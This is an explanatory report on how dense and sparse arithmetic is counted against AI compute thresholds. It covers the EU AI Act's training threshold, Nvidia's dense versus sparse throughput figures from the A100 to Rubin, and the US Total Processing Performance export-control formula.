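# Dense and sparse operation counting in AI compute thresholds

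## What it means to count operations, and what sparsity changes

Compute thresholds are limits in AI law stated as numbers of arithmetic operations. Some apply to the total additions and multiplications used to train a model, and others to the number of operations a chip can do per second. The best-known example is in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's research centre, lists the duties that follow. The developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Amendments in July 2026 postponed some other parts of the Act but left the obligations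 on general-purpose models in force, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a note on the legal-news site Mondaq.

Operation counts are attractive because a developer can estimate them before training starts and because they track a model's capability and cost, if imperfectly. But one training run can have several counts. A chip can skip multiplications by zero, and many models use only a small fraction of their parameters for any given word. Conventions differ on whether to include the omitted work, and the resulting totals can differ by a factor of two or, for some models, more than ten.

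### Operations and matrices

An operation is one addition or one multiplication of two numbers. If they are floating-point numbers, which computers store as a string of digits scaled by an exponent, the operation is a FLOP. Neural networks mostly multiply two numbers and add the product to a running sum. Engineers call that pair a multiply-accumulate, or MAC, and usually count it as two operations. Older textbooks on numerical computing counted the pair as one flop, so counts of the same computation could differ by a factor of two long before sparsity became an issue.

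FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations per second. The plural "FLOPs" can mean either a quantity of operations or a rate, so a forum post titled *Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs”* recommends writing FLOP for the quantity and FLOP/s for the rate. Multiplying the rate by time gives the quantity. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of satellite imagery, puts the peak throughput of Nvidia's H100 chip at about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s for dense arithmetic on 16-bit numbers. It calculates that one chip running at that rate for a year would do about 3.1 × 10^22 operations. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations therefore corresponds to about 320 H100-years at peak.

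The AI Act defines a floating-point operation more loosely than engineers do. The definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page is "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Read literally, this includes copying a number from one place to another, which the usual counts leave out. The definition does not mention zeros.

Nearly all the operations in training come from multiplying matrices. A layer of a language model multiplies a list of numbers, its activations, by a grid of learned numbers, its weights, which make up almost all of the model's parameters. Multiplying an m by k matrix by a k by n matrix gives a result with m × n entries. Each entry needs k MACs, and each MAC counts as two operations, so the total is 2 × m × k × n operations. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) reports measurements for one layer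 of BERT, an early language model. Matrix multiplications made up 99.80% of the operations in training but only 61% of the running time. Most of the remaining time went on normalisation steps that do very little arithmetic but move a lot of data. Counting only matrix multiplications therefore gives nearly the full number of operations but leaves out much of the running time. This is one reason why utilisation, the operations achieved per second divided by the peak, typically lies between 20% and 60% in language-model training, the range that Erben and colleagues give.

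### Six operations per parameter per token

Most estimates of training compute use a formula that follows easily from the number of operations in a matrix product. Suppose a layer has n weights, and one token (a word or piece of a word) passes through it.

1. In the forward pass, the layer computes its output. Each weight takes part in one MAC, which costs 2n operations.
2. In the backward pass, the training software works out how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can pass the correction to earlier layers. That is another matrix product of the same size: 2n.
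3. Also in the backward pass, it works out how the error depends on each weight, so that it can adjust the weight. That costs 2n again.

The sum is 6n. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave an early statement of this rule, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) still starts from the same two operations per parameter per token in the forward pass. If a developer freezes some of the weights, step 3 is not needed for those weights, and Erben and colleagues count four operations for each instead of six.

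The rule is an approximation. It omits the part of attention (the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones) that grows with the length of the text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the simple estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 with a detailed one of 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) has larger discrepancies for the older Llama 2 models, where a fuller count exceeds the rule's estimate by 12% to 20%. These errors matter near a threshold. For a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the rule gives 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU threshold, but a count 12% higher would exceed it.

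The discrepancy is bigger in runs that save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them during the backward pass. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) includes this repeated forward pass in its formula, which brings the count to roughly eight operations per parameter per token. The chips perform the extra two operations, but the finished model is the same. So even without sparsity, the executed count (what the hardware did) can exceed the textbook count by a third.

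### Where work can be left out

Sparsity has the opposite effect, and its simplest form is zeros in the weights. During or after training, developers can set some of the weights to zero, either in any position (unstructured sparsity) or in a regular pattern that suits the hardware. Nvidia's chips, for example, support a 2:4 pattern, in which at least two of every four consecutive weights are zero. Researchers commonly report the dense count multiplied by the fraction of weights that are not zero. *[Reproducibility Report] Rigging the Lottery* (2021), which re-examines a method for training sparse networks, reports this figure and notes that it is theoretical because it assumes hardware that can exploit zeros in any position. A chip without that ability still performs every operation in the dense count.

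Activations can also be zero, but their zeros are harder to exploit because their positions differ for every token, so the hardware or software has to find them at run time.

The remaining source of savings is the mixture of experts. Some layers of such a model contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them, as *MegaBlocks* (2022) describes. The parameters used for a given token are the active parameters. The others take up memory but require no arithmetic for that token. *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (2021) gives a formula for a design that sends each token to two experts in every other layer. Training this design takes about a third more operations than training the corresponding dense model, regardless of the number of experts. For mixture-of-experts models, the rule of thumb becomes six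 times *active* parameters times tokens, which *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) calls a good estimate of the total. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), already had a column in its compute table for the fraction of parameters active for each token.

The savings from expert routing and activation sparsity can be combined. *Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Model Execution* (2026) reports a 1.55-fold speed-up from skipping near-zero activations inside the experts the router had selected. The gain was modest partly because one of the matrix products in each expert still had to run in full to identify the small activations.

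For all sparse models, Erben and colleagues recommend counting only operations with active or non-zero parameters. This is hard to fault for a mixture of experts, since no chip carries out the arithmetic of an expert that the router did not select. It is less convincing for zeros in the weights, because a count of non-zero weights understates what the hardware executed if the chip does not skip the zeros. Elsewhere in the same study, they advise counting the operations actually performed for a different kind of efficient model, which is consistent with their advice on zero weights only if the chip skips them.

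### Skipping, gating and a worked example

*Sparseloop* (Wu, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) calls operations "ineffectual" when their result follows immediately from a zero, and distinguishes two ways hardware can handle them, gating and skipping. A chip that gates leaves its multiplier idle for the step in which the zero comes up, which saves energy but no time. A chip that skips goes straight to the next pair of non-zero numbers, which saves both. According to *SparseMap* (2025), the research chip Eyeriss gates, while its successor Eyeriss V2 and another research chip, SCNN, skip.

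Take a 4 by 4 matrix of weights in which half the entries are zero, and multiply it by the vector (1, 2, 3, 1).

| Row of the matrix | Products with the vector | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1, 0 | 2×1 + 0×2 + 1×3 + 0×1 | 5 |
| 0, 3, 0, 1 | 0×1 + 3×2 + 0×3 + 1×1 | 7 |
| 1, 0, 0, 2 | 1×1 + 0×2 + 0×3 + 2×1 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 4, 0 | 0×1 + 1×2 + 4×3 + 0×1 | 14 |

There are sixteen weights, hence sixteen MACs and 32 operations. That is the dense-equivalent count, the work needed if every entry took part. (Strictly there are 16 multiplications and 12 additions, but the convention of two per weight ignores this, and in rows thousands of entries long the difference vanishes.) What the hardware executes depends on its design:

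| Count | MACs | Operations | Steps on a single multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense-equivalent | 16 | 32 | n/a |
| Executed, no provision for zeros | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| Executed, zero gating | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Executed, zero skipping | 8 | 16 | 8 |

All of them produce the same four results. With gating, running time is a poor guide to the number of operations, because the multiplier was occupied for sixteen steps but worked in only eight of them. If the second entry of the vector were also zero, two more products would be zero. A chip that checks both weights and activations would then need only 6 MACs, or 12 operations, while a chip that checks only the weights would still execute 8 MACs.

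Skipping adds overhead because the hardware has to find the next useful pair of numbers quickly, which helps to explain why not all chips do it. Wu and colleagues warn that this overhead can outweigh the savings if skipping is poorly implemented. *Hardware Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Tensor Computations of ML Models* (2020) reports that gating cut the power use of a processing element in Eyeriss by 45%. When SCNN, which skips, had to process matrices without zeros, it reached only 79% of the speed of a conventional design and used 33% more energy.

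The factor of two in the example can determine whether a training run's operation count exceeds the EU threshold. A model with 200 billion weights, half of them zero throughout training on 13 trillion tokens, has a dense-equivalent count of about 1.6 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. If the hardware skipped the zeros in all three matrix products of each training step, the executed count would be about 7.8 × 10^24, which is below it.

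### Totals and rates

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and the 10^26 threshold in several American texts apply to the total over a training run, so a slow cluster can also reach them, given more time. Other limits apply to the peak rate at which a chip or cluster can perform operations, regardless of what it is used for. The US export-control metric for chips, Total Processing Performance, is of this second type. Number formats affect rates and totals differently. Halving the length of the numbers typically doubles a chip's rate, but Erben and colleagues would count each operation once in the total, whether it works on 8 bits or 32.

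Sparsity enters a total through the model, in the choice between all parameters and active or non-zero ones. It enters a rate through the datasheet, in the choice between the chip's peak on dense matrices and a higher peak that assumes zeros to skip. But the datasheet can affect a total as well, because there is a second way to estimate training compute: multiply the number of chips by their peak throughput, the training time and the utilisation. Two thousand H100s running for 100 days at 40% of their dense peak do about 6.8 × 10^24 operations. Put the doubled peak for 2:4 sparsity into the formula, leave the 40% as it was, and the answer is 1.4 × 10^25, past the EU line, although not one more operation has taken place. MoE-CAP

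*MoE-CAP* (2025), a benchmark for mixture-of-experts systems, calculates utilisation using only the experts that a token activates, the router and the attention layers, so that idle parameters do not inflate the result.

Erben and colleagues report that estimates from hardware and estimates from parameters usually agree, and differ by at most a factor of two even when some inputs are guesses. Because 2:4 sparsity also changes peak throughput by a factor of two, comparing the two estimates may not reveal whether someone used the dense or the sparse peak. For any legal threshold, datasheet or training run, one therefore has to ask which operations the figure includes and whether another defensible count would move the chip or model across the threshold.

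## Nvidia's sparse throughput figures, from the A100 to Rubin

Anyone who estimates a training run's operations from its hardware has to choose a peak throughput, and since 2020 Nvidia has published two for the same chip and number format. The A100, a data-centre chip launched that year, can multiply matrices of 16-bit numbers at 312 or 624 teraflop/s (trillion floating-point operations per second). The higher rate requires at least two of every four consecutive weights to be zero, which is called the 2:4 pattern. Nvidia has sometimes printed both figures and sometimes only the higher one. For Rubin, its 2026 chip, it gives one figure for training and a higher one for inference (running a trained model).

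### How a GPU skips half the weights

Most developers train and run AI models on chips called GPUs (graphics processing units). In Nvidia's GPUs, units called Tensor Cores do the matrix multiplication. The following example shows how 2:4 mode handles four consecutive weights from one row of a layer's matrix (0.9, −0.1, 0.05 and −0.6) and the four activations they multiply (2, 5, 4 and 1).

1. Before the model runs, software prunes it to the pattern. Of every four consecutive weights it keeps two, usually the largest in size, and sets the others to zero. The group becomes 0.9, 0, 0, −0.6.
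2. The software stores only 0.9 and −0.6, together with an index that records their positions, first and fourth. Two bits per surviving weight are enough for the index, so a group of 16-bit weights shrinks from 64 bits to 36.
3. When the layer runs, the Tensor Core uses the index to pick out the matching activations, 2 and 1, and ignores 5 and 4.
4. It then does two MACs instead of four: 0.9 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.2.

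The original four weights would have given 0.9. Setting a weight to zero can change the result, even though skipping the zero afterwards never does, so developers who prune a model usually train it further to let the remaining weights make up for the loss.

The regular pattern makes the zeros easy to skip. As Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis explain in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, the Tensor Core can locate the surviving values and run the multiplication at twice the rate. It avoids the search for useful pairs that slowed the research chip SCNN on matrices without zeros.

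The same regular pattern limits the speedup to a factor of two. A group with three zeros still takes two MACs, one of them wasted. A group with three non-zero weights does not fit the pattern, so a matrix with 90% of its weights at zero in random positions may not qualify until software prunes a few more. The A100 uses the same number of multipliers in dense and sparse modes, so it executes 312 trillion operations per second in both, and the 624 trillion figure is the dense-equivalent rate. Nvidia acknowledges this in its technical post on the A100 by labelling the sparse peaks "effective" TFLOPS.

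The doubling also applies only to matrix multiplication. In the BERT layer that Ivanov and colleagues measured, matrix multiplication took 61% of the running time. If that part ran twice as fast and everything else stayed the same, the layer would run 1.44 times as fast.

### The published peaks

The table gives dense and sparse peak throughput in trillions of operations per second. TF32, FP16, BF16, FP8 and FP4 are floating-point formats, and INT8 is an integer format. The number in each name is the format's length in bits, except in TF32.

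| Chip | TF32, dense / sparse | FP16 and BF16 | INT8 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 156 / 312 | 312 / 624 | 624 / 1,248 | no support | no support |
| H100 and H200 | 495 / 989 | 989 / 1,979 | 1,979 / 3,958 | 1,979 / 3,958 | no support |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 1,250 / 2,500 | 2,500 / 5,000 | not listed | 5,000 / 10,000 | 10,000 / 20,000 |
| Rubin | 2,000 / none given | 4,000 / none given | 250 / none given | 17,500 / none given | 35,000 / 50,000 |

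Nvidia's A100 datasheet lists the dense and sparse rates side by side, with an asterisk on the sparse one. The H100 datasheet lists only the sparse rates, with a note that they are half as high without sparsity. The H200 datasheet (2023) also lists only the sparse rates, with the footnote "With sparsity". The table's dense figures for the H100 and H200 are therefore half the printed ones. The H100 figures match those of Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputing hardware and lists dense and sparse rates separately. All the H100 and H200 figures are for the SXM version, which is faster than the plug-in card.

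Blackwell is the generation between the H200 and Rubin. Its dense FP4 rate comes from a comparison table in Nvidia's January 2026 post on Rubin. The other dense entries are calculated from Rubin's gains over Blackwell, which *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) reports as about 3.5-fold at FP8 and 1.6-fold at the longer formats. The sparse entries are calculated by assuming the usual doubling of the dense rate.

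2:4 sparsity and halving the number length each double the rate, so the same figure can be the peak for two different formats. On an H100, 989 teraflop/s is both the sparse TF32 peak and the dense FP16 peak, and 1,979 teraflop/s is both the sparse FP16 peak and the dense FP8 peak. A reader who finds "1,979 teraflop/s" in a report about a data centre cannot tell which it is. The format also matters when comparing chip generations. Rubin's INT8 rate is less than half of the A100's because Nvidia has moved almost all of the chip's capacity to short floating-point formats.

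Nvidia has tended to lead with the sparse peak at launch and in its advertising. Electronic Design reported at the A100's launch that the DGX A100, which has eight of the chips, delivered 5 petaflop/s (5,000 teraflop/s). That is about eight times the A100's sparse peak of 624 teraflop/s, or 4,992. Nvidia listed "4 petaFLOPS of FP8 performance" among the H200's key features, which is the sparse peak of 3,958 teraflop/s rounded up. Chu and colleagues write that in the generations before Rubin, Nvidia used 2:4 sparsity to double its "marketing FLOPs", which in Blackwell's case would turn 10 petaflop/s at FP4 into 20.

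Sparse figures also inflate comparisons between generations. Zhang's *A100 white paper*, a set of notes on Nvidia's document, reports that Nvidia put the A100's INT8 rate at 20 times that of its predecessor, the V100, and its FP16 rate at five times. Both multiples assume sparsity, which the V100 lacked. For dense operations, the A100's INT8 rate is 10 times the V100's and its FP16 rate is 2.5 times.

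The sparse peak is no longer twice the dense peak on every chip. Chu and colleagues report that the GB300, an upgraded Blackwell, has 50% more dense FP4 throughput than the GB200 but the same sparse throughput. Based on the figures above, that makes 15 petaflop/s dense and 20 sparse, a ratio of 1.33. Halving the GB300's sparse FP4 peak to estimate the dense one would give 10 petaflop/s, which is a third too low.

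### Rubin's two figures

Nvidia's Rubin datasheet of June 2026 lists 50 petaflop/s for inference and 35 for training on a single GPU, both in the company's 4-bit format, NVFP4. It labels the inference figure as sparse and the training figure as dense. Nvidia's product page uses the same labels.

Multiplying out the chip's hardware units gives about 35 petaflop/s, not 50. Chu and colleagues describe 224 processing blocks, each able to do 32,768 FP4 MACs per clock cycle, at 2.38 billion cycles per second. At two operations per MAC, the total is 224 × 32,768 × 2 × 2.38 × 10^9 = 3.49 × 10^16 operations per second, or 34.9 petaflop/s.

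Nvidia's labels were less clear at the start of the year. The inference row of its January table listed 50 petaflops for Rubin and 10 for Blackwell, with an asterisk leading to the words "Transformer Engine compute" (the Transformer Engine is the part of the GPU that manages short number formats). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reported a fivefold gain in inference and a 3.5-fold gain in training. But Blackwell's 10 is a dense rate, and the gain between dense rates is 3.5-fold for both inference and training. A chart in the June datasheet also compares sparse Rubin figures with dense Blackwell ones, but more openly. It projects ten times the output per megawatt for an eight-GPU Rubin server, and a note underneath states that Rubin runs sparse arithmetic and the older B200 runs dense. In July, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural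 optimizations for inference* called the headline figure "50 sparse PFLOPS".

Even specialists have misread Nvidia's throughput figures. An early SemiAnalysis article on Rubin listed the chip at 50 petaflop/s of *dense* FP4 compute. SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* put the dense figure at 33.3 petaflop/s, and Chu and colleagues, at the same firm, now put it at 35.

For a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin GPUs, Nvidia's product page lists 2 zettaflop/s for inference and 1.4 for training (a zettaflop is 10^21 operations). An estimate of a training run's total operations that combined the inference figure with a utilisation measured against the dense peak would be 43% too high.

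### What "adaptive compression" does

In its January post, Nvidia attributes the 50 petaflop/s to "hardware-accelerated adaptive compression" that it says preserves accuracy. Descriptions of the feature have since changed in ways that bear on what the chip leaves out.

In February, Chu and colleagues interpreted Rubin's adaptive compression as automatically finding and dropping zeros in the data while the chip runs. It would lose no information, because it would not set any other values to zero. The chip would run at 35 petaflop/s on data without zeros and get closer to 50 as the number of zeros increased.

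Nvidia's July 2026 post on the Rubin architecture describes a scheme closer to the old 2:4 one, but with the zeros in the activations instead of the weights. The post uses attention as its example.

1. The chip multiplies a matrix of queries by a matrix of keys in the ordinary dense way. The result is a table of scores, which measure how relevant each earlier token is to the current one.
2. As the chip loads the scores from a small memory beside the Tensor Cores, it converts them to compressed 2:4 form. It keeps two of every four scores and records their positions.
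3. The softmax step, which turns scores into shares that add up to one, processes only the survivors.
4. The chip multiplies the shares by a third matrix, the values, in sparse mode. The output is dense, so the rest of the model needs no change.

With n tokens and d numbers per token, each of the two matrix products in attention takes n²d MACs if every token attends to every other. Halving the MACs in only the second product cuts the total by a quarter, from 2n²d to 1.5n²d. Softmax handles half as many scores. This fits the claim in ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) that the steps after compression run about twice as fast, while attention as a whole gains less.

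ServeTheHome's live report on Nvidia's talk at an August chip conference adds that the feature also covers the feed-forward layers and the other matrix products around attention, that it skips "near-zero" values, and that operators switch it on with a flag. The February description was therefore wrong, or at least does not fit the feature as Nvidia now presents it, because the chip discards nonzero values and does so only when the feature is switched on. In most groups of four scores, the two smallest may hardly matter, but if three of the four tokens are relevant, the chip has to discard one of them.

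The figure of 50 petaflop/s remains odd. If 2:4 mode doubles the rate of multiplication, as Ibarra and colleagues write, a chip with a dense peak of 35 petaflop/s should have a sparse peak of 70. Nvidia's July post does not show how the company arrived at the lower number. Before January, according to Lockwood, Nvidia advertised a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs at 3.6 exaflop/s for FP4 inference and 1.2 exaflop/s for FP8 training, which is 50 and 16.7 petaflop/s per GPU. SemiAnalysis gave 33.3 petaflop/s for dense FP4 at the time, twice the FP8 figure. The dense FP4 rate later rose to 35 but the 50 did not change, so the sparse figure does not appear to be a fixed multiple of the dense one. Perhaps something other than the multipliers, such as the supply of data, limits sparse mode, or perhaps 50 was a target that Nvidia saw no reason to revise.

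Either way, 50 petaflop/s is a dense-equivalent rate. If all of it came from 2:4 multiplication, the chip would be executing 25 petaflop/s, which is less than it can execute in dense mode.

### Speed and accuracy in use

Nvidia's early demonstrations used BERT. At the A100's launch, *Inside the NVIDIA Ampere Architecture* (Krashinsky and Giroux, 2020) compared the chip's inference speed with that of two older chips. The A100 used 8-bit integers and sparsity, so the result combines the gain from the new chip with the gain from sparsity. Slides from ALCF (2021), the supercomputing centre at Argonne National Laboratory, compare the A100's speed with and without sparsity. The sparse version of BERT-Large ran 1.5 times as fast as the dense version, not twice as fast. The dense version handled 256 inputs at a time and the sparse version 49, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity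 either.

The first academic results on accuracy were encouraging. Mishra and colleagues (2021), most of them at Nvidia, trained networks densely, pruned them to the 2:4 pattern and then repeated the training with the zeros fixed. Zhou and colleagues (2021) trained sparse networks from scratch and let the positions of the zeros change during training. For ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, both methods ended within half a percentage point of the dense network's accuracy. But these were small models by today's standards. A developer who applied Mishra's method in full to a large language model would also need a second training run, which would add far more operations to the total than sparsity could save.

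Few developers seem to have used 2:4 sparsity. Ibarra and colleagues write that "nobody used" 2:4 weights, because doing so meant pruning and retraining a model. Chu and colleagues call adoption "minimal", especially with short number formats, where forcing half of the values to zero hurt accuracy most. Both articles come from SemiAnalysis and neither gives usage data, so "nobody" is best not taken literally. Chip designers' choices also suggest that adoption was low. Nvidia devoted the GB300's extra capacity to dense arithmetic only, and Chu and colleagues report that AMD, Nvidia's main rival in data-centre GPUs, removed structured sparsity for three short formats from its MI355X to save silicon.

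Rubin avoids the retraining, but it is still unclear how its pruning affects a model's answers. When Ibarra and colleagues wrote in July 2026, Nvidia had published no accuracy data, and they doubted that a chip could discard half the attention scores without reducing accuracy. Nvidia showed some data a month later. ServeTheHome reported that the sparse scores were close to the dense ones in a chart of benchmark results measured on real hardware, and that two versions of a generated portrait looked almost identical. The reporter noted that the portrait was a single handpicked example. The benchmark chart is better evidence, but it also comes from Nvidia, and independent laboratories have not yet repeated the results.

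There is even less evidence that sparsity speeds up Rubin. The cloud company CoreWeave published the first outside results in July, from a pre-production rack running the language model DeepSeek R1. At about 150 tokens per second per user, Rubin produced roughly ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200 had in 2025. Ibarra and colleagues, who had not verified the data, point out that the GB200's software has improved since then. They find Rubin about twice as productive as a GB300 on current software at low speeds per user, and about four times as productive at around 200 tokens per second. CoreWeave does not appear to have used the sparse mode. If so, Rubin's gains in this test came from its higher dense rate, faster memory and other changes, and they cannot support the 50 petaflop/s figure.

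### Why training gains less

For a training threshold, it matters more whether sparsity speeds up training. 2:4 weights can speed up at most two of the three matrix products in each training step. The forward pass can use the pattern directly.

The second product, which passes the error back to earlier layers, uses the same weights but sums along the columns of the matrix instead of the rows. A matrix with two zeros in every four entries of a row need not have two in every four entries of a column, so sparsity speeds up this product only if the developer chooses zeros that fit the pattern in both directions. The third product, which is used to adjust the weights, multiplies activations by errors. Since the weights are not an input, their zeros don't let the Tensor Core skip any input values.

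| Products in 2:4 mode | Operations executed per weight per token | Highest speed-up of the matrix arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1 |
| Forward pass only | 5 | 1.2 |
| Forward pass and error calculation | 4 | 1.5 |

Sparse weights alone therefore cannot bring a full training step up to the doubled peak; the activations or the errors would also need to contain zeros. Nvidia (2021) wrote in the A100 datasheet that sparsity "more readily benefits AI inference" but can also improve training. ServeTheHome reports that Nvidia presented Rubin's sparsity and compression as useful for both training and inference, but the training peaks in the Rubin datasheet are all dense.

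No developer is publicly known to have used 2:4 sparsity in a large training run. Some may have done so without disclosing it, since the leading companies publish few details of how they train their models. But the reported lack of interest in the feature and its modest gain make it unlikely that many have. The dense peak is therefore the sensible default for estimating training compute from hardware, and using the doubled peak requires evidence that the run used the sparse mode.

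A training run that did use sparsity could still raise a legal question, because its dense-equivalent count could be above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations while its executed count was below it. For example, a run with a dense-equivalent count of 1.1 × 10^25 operations would execute about 9.2 × 10^24 with a sparse forward pass, or 7.3 × 10^24 with sparsity in two of the three matrix products.

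### Whether to publish the sparse peak

In the 2021 datasheet, Nvidia justifies the figure by arguing that networks have millions or billions of parameters, that accurate predictions do not need all of them, and that a chip that can skip the rest does useful work faster. One can also argue that every peak is a ceiling, since language-model training falls well short of the dense peak too, and nobody thinks it dishonest to publish that. *The A100 Datacenter GPU and Ampere Architecture*, a technical paper on the chip, also gives the sparse rates as its "effective peak" and states that they include sparsity.

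Sparse peaks are only partly comparable to ordinary peaks. A developer can approach the dense peak with better software and the same model. Approaching the sparse peak of an A100 or H100 requires a different model, with half the weights removed, and the developer has to check that it still works. Rubin can use the same model but changes its intermediate results.

Qualcomm, an Nvidia competitor, argues against sparse throughput figures in *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS*. It defines dense TOPS (trillions of operations per second) by the number of MAC units on the chip at a given precision, and sparse TOPS with the 2:4 method as twice that, so a processor with 50 dense TOPS can be listed as having 100. Qualcomm says that its own figures are usually dense, which it calls the "true hardware performance", and that sparsity tends to reduce accuracy and complicates training and software. It recommends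 quantization instead, which keeps every weight and stores it with fewer bits.

Qualcomm has an interest in a convention that halves a rival's figures. Its preferred method, using shorter numbers, is open to part of the same objection because it also raises the advertised rate and can reduce accuracy. But a chip running 4-bit arithmetic executes the operations counted in its dense 4-bit peak, whereas a chip in 2:4 mode skips half of the advertised operations. Qualcomm advises asking whether any figure is dense or sparse and at what precision, and this advice applies equally to its own products.

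Chu and colleagues raise the more damaging objection that customers ignored the feature for years while Nvidia kept advertising its doubled rates. They think Rubin's version will see more use because it works on existing models, but report that many engineers doubt it and that the 50 petaflop/s figure may be "purely marketing". Nvidia could answer much of this criticism by printing the dense rate beside the sparse one, as it did for the A100. Regulators would then not have to work out the dense rate themselves. Until the GB300 they could halve the sparse rate, but now they need a second published number.

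## The US export-control metric for chips

Nvidia publishes both dense and sparse peaks for its chips, but an export rule needs one score per chip. The US government chose the dense peak in October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, first restricted sales of AI chips to China. The restriction is entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of goods whose export may need a licence. Exporters calculate each chip's score, called Total Processing Performance (TPP), to determine which rules apply.

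The choice between the dense and sparse peak does not affect how Nvidia's most powerful chips are classified, because both scores are far above every threshold. It does affect the H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and the H200, for which BIS has considered sales to China case by case since January 2026. Under the current thresholds, using the sparse peak would move each of these two chips above a threshold it now falls below.

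### The formula

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a correction notice from February of that year, reprints the whole entry. Its technical notes contain this formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillions of MACs per second the chip could do in theory. The factor of 2 is there because a MAC counts as two operations, so the datasheet figure is usually twice the MacTOPS. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their TPPs.

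For the H100, the calculation goes as follows.

1. The dense peak at 8 bits is 1,979 trillion operations per second, half the sparse figure on the datasheet.
2. At two operations per MAC, the MacTOPS is 989.5.
3. The TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832.

Bit length is in the formula because a chip works faster on shorter numbers. The H100 does 989.5 trillion dense operations per second at 16 bits and twice as many at 8 bits. Multiplying by the bit length gives 15,832 in both cases, so the score does not depend on which format the exporter picks. If the two inputs to a multiplication differ in length, the longer one counts, so multiplying a 4-bit weight by a 16-bit activation counts as a 16-bit operation.

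On some chips, TPP varies by number format, and the exporter has to use the highest value. Nvidia's Rubin, for example, has a TPP of 140,000 at FP4 and FP8, 64,000 at FP16, and only 2,000 for 8-bit integers, based on its peak dense throughput. If exporters could choose the format, they could use the integer figure to present Rubin, one of the world's fastest AI chips, as weaker than an H20.

### Where the dense rule came from

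Under a separate note, exporters must assume the highest rate that the manufacturer claims "in annual or brochure", apparently a misprint of the 2022 wording, "a manual or brochure". The H100 and H200 datasheets print only the sparse peak, so exporters would use the sparse figure if this note applied alone. But under another note, if a chip can process both sparse and dense matrices, its TPP values are "the values for processing of dense matrices (e.g., without sparsity)".

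This sentence has been in the chip controls since they began. It was the fifth technical note in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), with "TOPS" where the current text has "TPP". The metric was then bit length multiplied by TOPS, with a threshold of 4,800. The threshold applied only to chips that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with chips other than ordinary memory.

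A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) rewrote the entry. It had received 43 comments on the 2022 controls, and several called the calculation unclear. One commenter pointed out that BIS had not defined an "operation" and that the industry had no consistent definition either. BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous.

Ambiguity about bit length could change a chip's score as much as sparsity does. Under the 2022 notes, the bit length was that of the longest input *or output* of an operation. Tensor Cores often multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the products in 32 bits. Counting the 32-bit output would have given the A100 a score of 312 × 32 = 9,984, twice the 4,992 that follows from its 16-bit inputs. BIS probably intended the lower score, since its example multiplied 16-bit floating-point rates by 16.

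The 2022 notes also had a convention for computing units that do not execute ordinary machine instructions, such as artificial neurons. Each time a unit updated an output from N inputs, the update counted as 2N − 1 operations. On a literal reading, a MAC counted as five operations because it has three inputs (two numbers to multiply and a running sum).

TPP removed both problems because exporters now count MACs and look only at the inputs to the multiplication. BIS developed the new notes with its technical advisory committee on information systems. Its summary of the comments on entry 3A090 does not mention sparsity, and BIS kept the dense rule almost word for word in the rewrite. It did not keep the condition on data transfer, although it told one commenter in the same document that it had.

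The dense rule still appears to be in force. A January 2026 rule on sales to China uses the definition of TPP in the same notes and leaves the Commerce Control List unchanged. The copy of the export regulations on the website CustomsMobile, which the site last checked on 26 August 2026, still refers applicants to the notes on 3A090 for calculating TPP.

### Thresholds and performance density

Since October 2023 the entry has combined TPP with performance density, which is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic dies (the pieces of silicon that compute). The area excludes memory dies and any logic dies made with older, planar transistors.

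| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Below a TPP of 4,800, the entry covers only chips that companies design or market for data centres.

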